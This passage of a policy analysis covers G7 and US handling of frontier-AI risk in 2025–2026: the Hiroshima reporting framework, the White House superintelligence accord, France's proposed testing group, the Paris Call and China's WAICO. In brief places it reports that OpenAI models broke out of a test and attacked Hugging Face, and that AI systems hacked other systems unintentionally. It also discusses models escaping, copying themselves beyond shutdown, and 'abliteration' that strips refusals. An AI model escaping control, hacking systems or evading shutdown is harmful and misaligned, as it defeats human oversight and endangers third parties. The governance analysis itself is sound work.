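On 11 February 2025, four days after the OECD opened the reporting framework, the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit statement. According to eWeek, about 60 countries signed, including Canada, Japan, India and China. They made a non-binding pledge to keep AI inclusive, sustainable and "safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement included the Hiroshima AI Process only in its list of existing initiatives, and the signatories set no limit on severe risk.

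Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's reasons in a speech at the summit. He accused Europe of "excessive regulation", criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, and warned against associating with "authoritarian" governments, evidently meaning China. But he did want international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". The Hiroshima code comes fairly close to what he described, since it is voluntary and China had no part in writing it.

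The US refusal to sign in Paris is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the Hiroshima process. The United Kingdom also declined to sign, and has since approved the same G7 texts on AI as its partners. Vance was also not alone in complaining about European rules. eWeek reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, conceded that week that the EU had "too much overlapping regulation".

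In February 2026, the United States endorsed the declaration of the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi. The declaration was also voluntary and mostly concerned wider access to AI and its benefits, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how much severe risk Washington would accept.

### The complaint about vague codes

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, it listed the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks. It complained that too many of these efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas contrary to American values, and it also objected to Chinese influence. It did not criticise all of the efforts, and it did not name the Hiroshima code.

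The criticism only partly fits the code. The code is vague, since the G7 members never settled when a risk becomes unreasonable. It is hard to call it burdensome, because participation is voluntary and the OECD expected companies to need only three or four hours for the first questionnaire. China had no influence on the text. When the White House criticized cultural agendas, it may have had in mind language like the code's on harmful bias and disinformation. The OECD used softer vocabulary in version 2.0 of its questionnaire, which may have made that version easier for American officials to praise, but the code still has its 2023 wording.

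The complaints about vagueness and burden also conflict. Defining the code's terms would make it less vague, but a definition of unreasonable risk would probably require companies to do more testing or hold some models back. An administration that disliked both vagueness and burden could reasonably prefer to leave the code alone, or to write precise domestic rules, which it would control.

*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the administration wanted robust American participation in international bodies, rather than withdrawal, because China might otherwise take America's place. Steptoe was unsure whether Washington would propose new standards. *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that countering Chinese influence in these organisations takes money and staff, and that the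 administration's other policies were working against that.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* does address severe risk. Its summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures among the plan's priorities. The White House thus treated dangerous capabilities as a matter for American agencies and looked to international bodies mainly to promote American technology and values.

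### Four texts that Washington approved

The four G7 texts are better evidence of American policy towards the process than the Paris statement, because the United States could have blocked any sentence in them.

| G7 text | Hiroshima AI Process | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement, Kananaskis, June 2025 | Named five times, mainly as a way to build trust | Nothing specific |
| Ministers' declaration, Montreal, December 2025 | Recognition for the reporting framework | Nothing specific |
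| Digital ministers' declaration, Paris, May 2026 | Praise for version 2.0 of the framework | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological misuse |
| Leaders' statement, Evian, June 2026 | Not named | Possible risks to finance and cybersecurity |

American officials used their power to block texts at the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) quotes a senior Canadian official as saying that the United States wanted weaker language on Ukraine than the others had proposed, and that no joint statement on the war resulted. The leaders agreed on an AI statement at the same summit, so the administration evidently found it acceptable.

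The United States accepted language that was mostly about business. In the statement, the G7 (2025) leaders planned to use the outcomes of the Hiroshima process to "foster trust" among small firms and their customers, and promised to raise awareness of the reporting framework. They wanted AI to be "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The word "safe" appears only in the title of a 2024 plan. The leaders did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

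*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) criticised the near absence of frontier AI from the Kananaskis summit and described it as part of a wider shift from safety towards innovation and competition. The United States alone can't fairly be blamed for that absence, since the EU had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive that year and the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

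Six months later in Montreal, the G7 ministers recognised the reporting framework's role in "facilitating user trust" and "the interest in its continued uptake". The second phrase is lukewarm, an acknowledgement of interest with no commitment to act. The ministers did ask the OECD for guidance to help users understand the published reports, which was sensible because the first ones were hard to compare.

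The declaration of 29 May 2026 is the strongest evidence of continued American backing. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the United States and the other six members agreed to it after months of negotiation. In it, the G7 (2026) digital ministers commended the revised reporting framework, called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together, and supported efforts to attract more participants.

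The ministers went further on severe risk than either of the 2025 texts. They acknowledged that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They did not mention nuclear weapons, which are in the 2023 code, or any case in which an AI system itself gets out of control. Seven weeks later, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

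The ministers also promised discussions with the OECD and an international network of government AI testers to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", which are methods for working out how dangerous a model is. The United States approved this plan. Governments would find it hard to agree on a limit on risk without comparable measurements, but these would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The invented companies Alder and Birch, for example, agreed on the facts and still reached opposite decisions.

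Governments described the deal differently at home. *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying the agreements would help to ensure AI is "developed safely and responsibly". The declaration's own phrase was again "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". The difference may only be stylistic, but a British reader would think the G7 had promised rather more on safety than it had.

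None of this praise is for the code of conduct itself. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the ministers recommitted to the principles and the code. In the two 2025 texts, the code appears only in the name of its reporting framework, and in May 2026 the ministers did not mention it at all. The Trump administration has therefore backed the questionnaire and, in general terms, the process, but it has not renewed the Biden administration's approval of the sentence ruling out systems whose risks are "not acceptable".

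The Evian summit followed less than three weeks later, in June 2026. In his closing press conference, *G7*, Macron (2026) listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking. None was devoted to AI. Frontier AI got one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and potential risks with technology companies, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information.

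This does not amount to a rejection of the Hiroshima process, because the statement was about economic growth and the G7 had given up on a single communiqué that covered everything. But the leaders wrote that paragraph "in light of the rapid advancement" of frontier models. When that advance worried them, they turned to finance officials and cybersecurity agencies rather than to the process their digital ministers had just praised.

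Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the leaders as agreeing at Evian to "common standards" for assessing AI models. Those words are not in the growth statement. They may come from another of the nine texts, perhaps the one on children's safety online, so they are not good evidence of an agreement on frontier risk until their source is checked.

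### Anthropic's models and the "trusted partners"

On 12 June, five days before the Evian leaders' statement, the US government, acting alone, barred non-Americans inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic. According to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), the order cited an unspecified national security concern and forced the company to suspend access for all its customers. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at short notice.

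Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead. The administration went from worrying that voluntary checks would slow American companies to cutting off everyone's access to two American models.

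Officials had a serious case for acting, and people who want governments to restrain dangerous models can hardly object in principle when a government does so. Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could repair them, but Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, reported that cybersecurity experts feared attackers could use it on the same systems. If officials had learned of an immediate danger, consulting six other governments first would have delayed their response and might have alerted the people they were worried about.

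However, nationality is a poor way to tell safe users from dangerous ones. The order applied to both a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital and a foreign spy, but it did not target an American criminal.

The other G7 governments were mainly alarmed by how dependent they were. On his way to the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Macron accepted that such models could be dangerous but called the restriction "a bad thing" in some respects, according to Financial Express. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American moves to make companies act responsibly with powerful new models, but insisted that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best ones.

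At Evian the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models despite the restrictions. Reuters reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and that they would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. In July, Bitter listed a US-led programme of this kind among the reported outcomes of the session.

A scheme like this would have given American allies something they badly wanted, and Washington would have had to work hard to choose partners and supervise their use. But it concerned who may use a model, not how dangerous a model may be. A trusted partner would not necessarily see the evidence behind an American restriction or have any say in the next one.

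Macron described a more ambitious plan at his press conference, for a platform on which democracies would cooperate and "jointly establish common standards" for frontier models. He told reporters that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon". This is the host's account, and none of the unanimous statements he listed includes the plan.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the administration produced a text of its own on severe risk. Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, on behalf of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is a single page long. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describe four layers of control that each company should have:

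1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that people fix any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

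The controls should also prevent AI systems from unintentionally hacking into other systems, which is a limited form of loss of control. Companies had disclosed several such incidents over the summer. The accord is more specific on this point than the G7's 2023 list of risks.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But at Evian, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law.

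The OECD publishes the reports companies write under the Hiroshima framework but does not check them. The accord has an outside auditor check a company's safeguards, but the findings go to the company's board, and neither account of the text mentions a duty to publish them or a link to the Hiroshima process. If companies included their auditors' conclusions in their OECD reports, customers and foreign governments would learn more than they can from either scheme alone.

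The accord and the Hiroshima framework also have different participants. Meta and xAI are part of the accord but have never filed a report with the OECD. Microsoft and Amazon reported under the Hiroshima framework in 2025 but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and (if the unnamed entries in the register are its own) Google have both signed and reported.

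The accord adds little on how much risk is tolerable. An auditor could confirm that Alder's filter stops 98 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen, as Alder intended, but the published accounts mention no standard by which the auditor could find 98 per cent too low. The companies have agreed to let someone check whether their safeguards work as designed, but each company still decides what its safeguards should achieve.

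### Who is doing the work

There is no sign that the administration has withdrawn American approval of the 2023 texts. Keeping that approval was partly a matter of convenience, because the G7 code is voluntary and dropping it would have annoyed six allies without relieving companies of any legal duties. Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, did impose such duties. The later praise for the reporting framework is stronger evidence of American support, because officials in Washington had to agree to the wording.

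American companies are also still reporting, and Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and probably Google all had new reports in the OECD's register by the end of November 2026. They account for less of the recent growth in reporting companies than press coverage suggested. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, relaying Le Monde, included Google, OpenAI and Amazon among 56 companies that had newly joined in May, though all three had reported the year before. Clubic (2026) described all 56 as French, which cannot be right either, though France did recruit many of the newcomers. No federal rule on frontier AI depends on these reports, so companies presumably file them for their customers, reputations or dealings with other governments, and could continue even if the administration lost interest.

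The US government has put much less visible effort into the Hiroshima process than into testing frontier AI at home. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents the testing agreements that the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, signed with developers in May as evidence of a new concern with safety. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI". The work had a shaky start, as Fall's predecessor had reportedly lost the job after four days, but the government put staff and money into it and negotiated with companies.

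That domestic work is also less open than the G7's. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The advocates could not read the rules of that review, whereas anyone can read OpenAI's answers to the OECD, however incomplete they are. There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker, but it is harder to see why the procedure had to be secret.

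Since January 2025 the United States has agreed to the G7's work on the process, but there is no public sign that it has proposed clarifying the code, adding a risk to its list or making reports easier to verify. Other governments have done most of the visible work. In May 2026 G7 ministers credited Japan with starting the process and Italy and Canada with advancing the reporting framework, and France then brought in dozens of its own companies. That autumn the US administration declined to join a new G7 group on frontier AI, partly, according to UA.News, out of concern about unnecessary bureaucracy.

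It is easy for the United States to agree while another country holds the G7 presidency. When it takes over the presidency in 2027, American officials will have to decide whether the digital ministers meet about AI safety at all and, if they do, who drafts the text.

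## The French proposal for a G7 group on frontier AI

In the autumn of 2026, France asked the other G7 members to set up a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information about risks and incidents. Until then, the G7 texts on AI that the Trump administration had approved required little of the United States beyond agreeing to the wording. A testing group would have needed staff, access to models and members willing to tell the six other governments when something had gone wrong. The proposal was therefore the hardest test so far of whether the Hiroshima process can be extended. The United States declined to join, and the group had not been formed by the end of November.

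### What France and Canada had in mind

The proposal probably grew out of the platform for cooperation that Macron announced at the Evian summit in June. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported that he expected several democratic powers to start building the platform within months. At meetings in September and on 20 October, Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, pressed her G7 counterparts for a commitment. Jiji Press described the October meeting as the digital ministers' first since May, so the September one was presumably informal.

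*Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (topontiki.gr, 2026), a Greek article relaying Politico Europe's report, gives the fullest account of the proposal. Le Hénanff told the French Senate on 4 November that the group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and exchanged information about possible risks and incidents. The article mentions no budget, members or rule on how the group would get access to models before release.

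On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about a separate idea, an international "technology stability board", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would evaluate models before companies released them. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

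That comparison suggests a more modest body than the one Solomon described. The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to watch for dangers to the financial system and coordinate national regulators. It does not inspect banks, and its recommendations have no legal force. A board that examined AI models before release would do the kind of work that finance ministers have always left to national supervisors.

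Testers would also need a standard to judge the results against. The invented companies Alder and Birch have models that help a beginner plan six of the ten stages in making a pathogen. A G7 group could have confirmed that result, but the governments would still have had to decide whether six stages was too many. Neither France nor Canada is known to have proposed an answer. The group could still have been useful, because seven governments can hardly discuss a limit on risk when only one or two of them have seen the test results.

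### The chair's statement of 20 October

All seven countries, the EU and the OECD took part in the online meeting on 20 October. 春夏冬 describes the French chair's statement on AI in detail, using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The chair's October text repeated the kinds of misuse that the ministers had listed in May and added unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime. Only the chair approved the October text, so the addition does not show that Washington now accepts loss of control as a subject for the G7.

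The ministers also discussed how developers could find, assess and reduce risks both before and after a model goes on the market. These measures are close to the first two actions of the 2023 code. The chair noted that approaches within the members' jurisdictions were converging, and called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

For that work, the chair recommended using existing frameworks and organisations, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. The recommended resources include the Hiroshima reporting framework, the international network of government AI testers, an OECD working party and several standards organisations. 春夏冬 sees an advantage for Japan, which can bring a framework it already helps to run instead of negotiating over a new institution. However, the framework collects yearly, unverified answers from developers,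 which could help officials see who has a policy on incidents but would be of little use during an incident.

The high-level group appears in the statement only as an option. According to the chair, the members "were able to consider" several ways of strengthening coordination, including a dedicated group. The group's purpose had also narrowed to helping the different branches of the G7 work together, especially if a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affected several of them at once. The statement includes nothing about the group testing models, although Le Hénanff told the Senate that this was part of the plan. France may have reduced the group's role to get American agreement.

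Even the smaller job was worth doing. The G7 has four existing channels that might deal with an AI emergency, and they report to different ministers:

| Channel | Who takes part or oversees it |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital ministries |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities |
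| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries, under the French presidency |

If a model under test in one G7 country escaped and broke into a bank in another, the cybersecurity agencies would look for the flaw it had used, and the financial authorities would check whether other banks were exposed. Diplomats would deal with the government of the country where the test took place. Only the digital ministries would be likely to ask the developer why its safeguards had failed, and the bank's supervisors might need that answer within hours.

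### Why Washington refused

Le Hénanff told the senators that there was no joint declaration because the United States was not prepared "at this stage" to issue one with the other six members, as topontiki.gr quotes her. The United States had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this and said that France would keep working on the subject "as Europeans", with help from its national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria.

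A White House official, speaking anonymously according to UA.News, told Politico Europe that the body France proposed lacked clearly defined responsibilities and risked creating "unnecessary bureaucracy". The official pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI, as a place where government and industry already work together.

The first objection has some force. France at different times described a group that would test models, which would need laboratories and security clearances, and a group that would connect four sets of officials, which would need little more than a contact list and staff to answer calls. A government could reasonably want to know which it was joining. But an unclear mandate is usually a reason to negotiate a clearer one. The Americans could have proposed the smaller version, or a trial limited to incidents, and there is no public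 sign that they did.

The complaint about bureaucracy is harder to judge. A fifth body could easily mean more meetings, but according to the chair's statement, its purpose was to stop the other four from working separately. The Super Intelligence Force cannot do this because it is an American body and the problem is communication among seven governments.

American officials may have had a stronger, unstated reason. Most frontier developers are American, and the US government gets early access to many of their models, so it would have supplied much of the information in any exchange, some of which is classified. But the other members would also have had something to offer. Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, and a European government might be the first to notice an attack on a European company.

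The American request may also have been sincere. The Super Intelligence Force is due to make its recommendations in February 2027, and if that is the assessment Washington had in mind, asking the others to wait a few months was not unreasonable. An administration still deciding whether to require incident reports at home will not want to promise them abroad. The delay also suits the administration because the United States will hold the G7 presidency by February.

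Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December. Washington has not publicly agreed, and France has published no agenda for them. The timing is poor, since the task force will not have reported and the French presidency will have only weeks left. France could perhaps get a promise that the subject will stay on the G7's agenda in 2027.

### The Paris call

Five days after Le Hénanff spoke to the Senate, Macron met by video with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced a declaration that governments and companies could sign together, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It was not a G7 text, so the United States had no veto over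 it.

The signatories made three main commitments, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full:

1. They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover dangerous misuse and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
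2. Everyone in the AI industry is accountable according to their role. Developers will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and will be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
3. Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. Governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential and protected way to report their concerns.

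The provision on shutting models down covers internal use, where the 2023 code and the EU's rules are weakest. OpenAI has now promised to be able to stop a model like the one behind most of the July attack. The provision is limited, however, to what is "within their control". A company can switch off its own computers, but that would not stop a model that had copied itself to someone else's.

The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It works on models whose weights anyone can download. The signatories made no specific promise about it, probably because some of them publish weights themselves.

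The Paris call is stricter than the code about who decides how much risk is tolerable. Under the code, each developer judges its own risk, while the Paris signatories accept that a national authority may set the standard and oversee compliance. That helps only where an authority has set a standard, and neither American nor EU authorities have set a common limit on acceptable risk.

The third commitment contains a much weaker version of the French proposal. The signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They could have promised such a mechanism outright without American approval, so some of them probably had doubts of their own or wanted the United States to be able to join later.

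The signatories list the Hiroshima process first among efforts that have "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, ahead of the company commitments made in Seoul in 2024 and the Evian meeting, but they give it no further role. They turned to the international network of government testers to compare evaluations, and they promised a public repository without mentioning the OECD's register. The OECD would be an obvious host for the repository because it took part in the meeting and already publishes companies' reports in a common format.

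The French announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties (Libnanews, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call lacked means of enforcement. The Hiroshima code has the same weaknesses, but it at least has the backing of all seven G7 governments and the EU.

### Who signed

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations also signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the American government had not. Amazon and xAI are not on the list either.

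The Dutch government published a longer list the next day, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. If that list were right, four of the seven G7 countries would have signed. The table compares the lists for the G7 members.

| G7 member | Took part on 9 November | First list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes, as host | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Not listed | No | No |
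| Italy | Not listed | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Treasury secretary | No | No |
| European Union | Not listed | No | No |

The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong about Japan. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, said Japan had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders Arab48 recorded as taking part, so officials in The Hague may have mistaken the attendance list for the list of signatories.

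This casts doubt on the British signature as well. Libnanews' account of Downing Street's report mentions that Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, but it does not mention him signing. The call remains open, so Britain may have joined after the first list appeared. Until Britain confirms that it signed, Canada and France are the only G7 members that can safely be counted as signatories.

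Japan's decision not to sign matters more than the number of countries that signed, because the Japanese government started the Hiroshima process and has promoted it ever since, and the text presents that process as groundwork. Japan had little time to decide. Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* reports that the French invitation arrived only in the second half of the previous week. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, acknowledged the danger at the meeting, saying that misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control were new security challenges and that countries could not do without international cooperation. She said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, much as the G7 had written in its 2023 code.

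France promised to continue "as Europeans", but only three EU countries signed. Germany and Italy did not, and Arab48 found no official EU representative among the participants. A common framework for evaluating frontier models would need the cooperation of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on those models.

### What the foreign ministers agreed

While Macron was gathering signatures, the G7 foreign ministers were also meeting in Paris. France had put AI safety on the official programme. But in a post quoted by ixbt.com's *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа*, US secretary of state Marco Rubio promised to promote an innovation agenda to secure the future of "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

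The ministers still agreed on a joint declaration, which France Diplomatie published, so Rubio approved a text with a passage on advanced AI only days after the White House had defended its refusal of the French group. According to the Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*, the ministers recognised in that passage that AI carries social and economic risks and that malicious actors could use it for cyberattacks and crime, and they stressed the importance of safety in how governments manage it. Day.Az's *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb* gives the same summary and lists advanced AI models among the declaration's topics, which also include port security and critical minerals.

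The Paris call, with its repository, shutdown mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers, is much more specific than the foreign ministers' declaration, but the declaration is the better guide to what the G7 as a whole will accept. Within the same two weeks, the United States agreed that advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and refused to help set up a body to deal with that danger. Bessent's attendance at Macron's meeting is consistent with this, because it committed the United States to nothing. American officials are evidently willing to discuss the risks with allies but have not yet accepted a shared task that would continue after the meeting.

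### The American presidency in 2027

The United States already has a veto in the G7. When it takes over the presidency in January 2027, it will also control the agenda and the first draft, and it will have the right to publish a chair's statement when the members disagree. France used that right in October to put loss of control and the high-level group on record, an option the other six members will not have in 2027.

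The administration's conduct as G20 chair in 2026 gives some idea of how it would run the G7. According to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), it used a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in September to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns anyway. An American G7 presidency run the same way would probably give more time to exports and adoption than to testing, and might replace the vocabulary of 2023 with talk of super intelligence.

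The OECD can keep the reporting framework going without American help, but other work would be harder to continue. In May the digital ministers promised discussions on making risk assessment methods easier to compare, and these need someone to organize them.

The United States could bring about a better outcome. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends compulsory incident reporting in February, the administration will have its own scheme and a reason to want foreign companies to face similar duties. It could then propose that the G7 adopt a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, and it may well find the French idea easier to accept as an American proposal. The EU already has such deadlines, so the two sides would have specific terms to negotiate. The 2023 code offers a precedent, since much of it came from commitments the White House had already obtained from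 American companies.

The same route is much less likely to produce a limit on risk, because American officials have no domestic limit to offer their partners. If the Americans keep the subject off the agenda, the other six members can meet outside the G7, as some did in November, or wait for the British presidency in 2028.

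## China's absence and the wider circle of countries

Dozens of governments outside the G7 have joined the Friends Group that supports the Hiroshima process, but China, home to the strongest AI developers outside the United States, has not. It has founded its own AI organisation and begun talks with the United States. Britain hopes to reach an AI agreement in the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, the United States and the European Union.

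| Group or arrangement | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Member | Takes part | No |
| Friends Group | Member | Member | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies can file | Companies can file | Companies cannot file |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | No | Founder |
| US–China AI dialogue | Yes | No | Yes |
| G20 | Member | Member | Member |

### The Friends Group and its partners

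Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬.

Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little. *Supporters* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported that Kishida said members would work to implement the principles and the code, but a government can join without passing a law or asking any company to file a report.

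The Partners' Community, which is for companies and international organisations, started at the Friends Group's first face-to-face meeting, held in Tokyo in February 2025. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank in its October 2025 list of members. A year later the community had 52 members.

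The Action Plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), dated 16 March 2026, sets out what all these supporters would do, again on a voluntary basis. Half of it concerns governance. For example, the OECD, Japan and Thailand run workshops on the reporting framework, and Egypt and Singapore help lead seminars. Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School, the Korean school that also reports to the OECD, are studying how the Hiroshima texts fit with other frameworks. The other half is about spreading AI, with training courses from the World Bank and programmes for students in developing countries.

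Many of the 20 entries in the plan's annex describe work that the partners were doing anyway. Autodesk, an American software company, mentions more than 40 "AI transparency cards" it has already published. Only one entry, a workshop on risk modelling offered by the European non-profit SaferAI, is devoted to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Risk modelling means working out how a harm could happen and how likely it is. Governments would need such estimates to state a risk tolerance, but none of them led this work. The US government leads no project in the plan, and the American entries come from companies and private associations.

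The G7 has also kept its own talks on frontier risk separate. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the digital ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026, but only for the session on protecting children online. Egypt, which helps lead seminars on AI governance for the Friends Group, therefore did not take part when ministers discussed loss of control.

### Could a Chinese developer file a report?

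A developer based in China cannot file a report, because China meets none of the OECD's conditions for eligible countries. The rule concerns where an organisation is based and does not mention ownership, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan might be able to file. No Chinese developer is known to have filed.

Joining the Friends Group does not make a country's companies eligible for the reporting framework. UDLAP, a Mexican university, recommends opening the framework to more of the group's countries, which would make the reports more varied.

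At least one Chinese company has made comparable promises. In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the OECD now cites in its question on thresholds. If the OECD let Zhipu answer that question, readers could compare its answer with OpenAI's. The security risk would be small, since the reports are public and contain no secrets. The political difficulty might be greater, because a Chinese company would then appear under the HAIP Brand, and the United States would probably object.

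### What China wants instead

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, less than two weeks before the G7 published its code. In it, China supported talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI, called for testing systems according to their level of risk, and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development. China did not name the G7, but the description could apply to it.

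China later created a body of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards.

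China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. That is slightly at odds with Xi's 2023 initiative, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China may want a forum where developing countries outnumber the G7 more than it wants to work through the UN itself.

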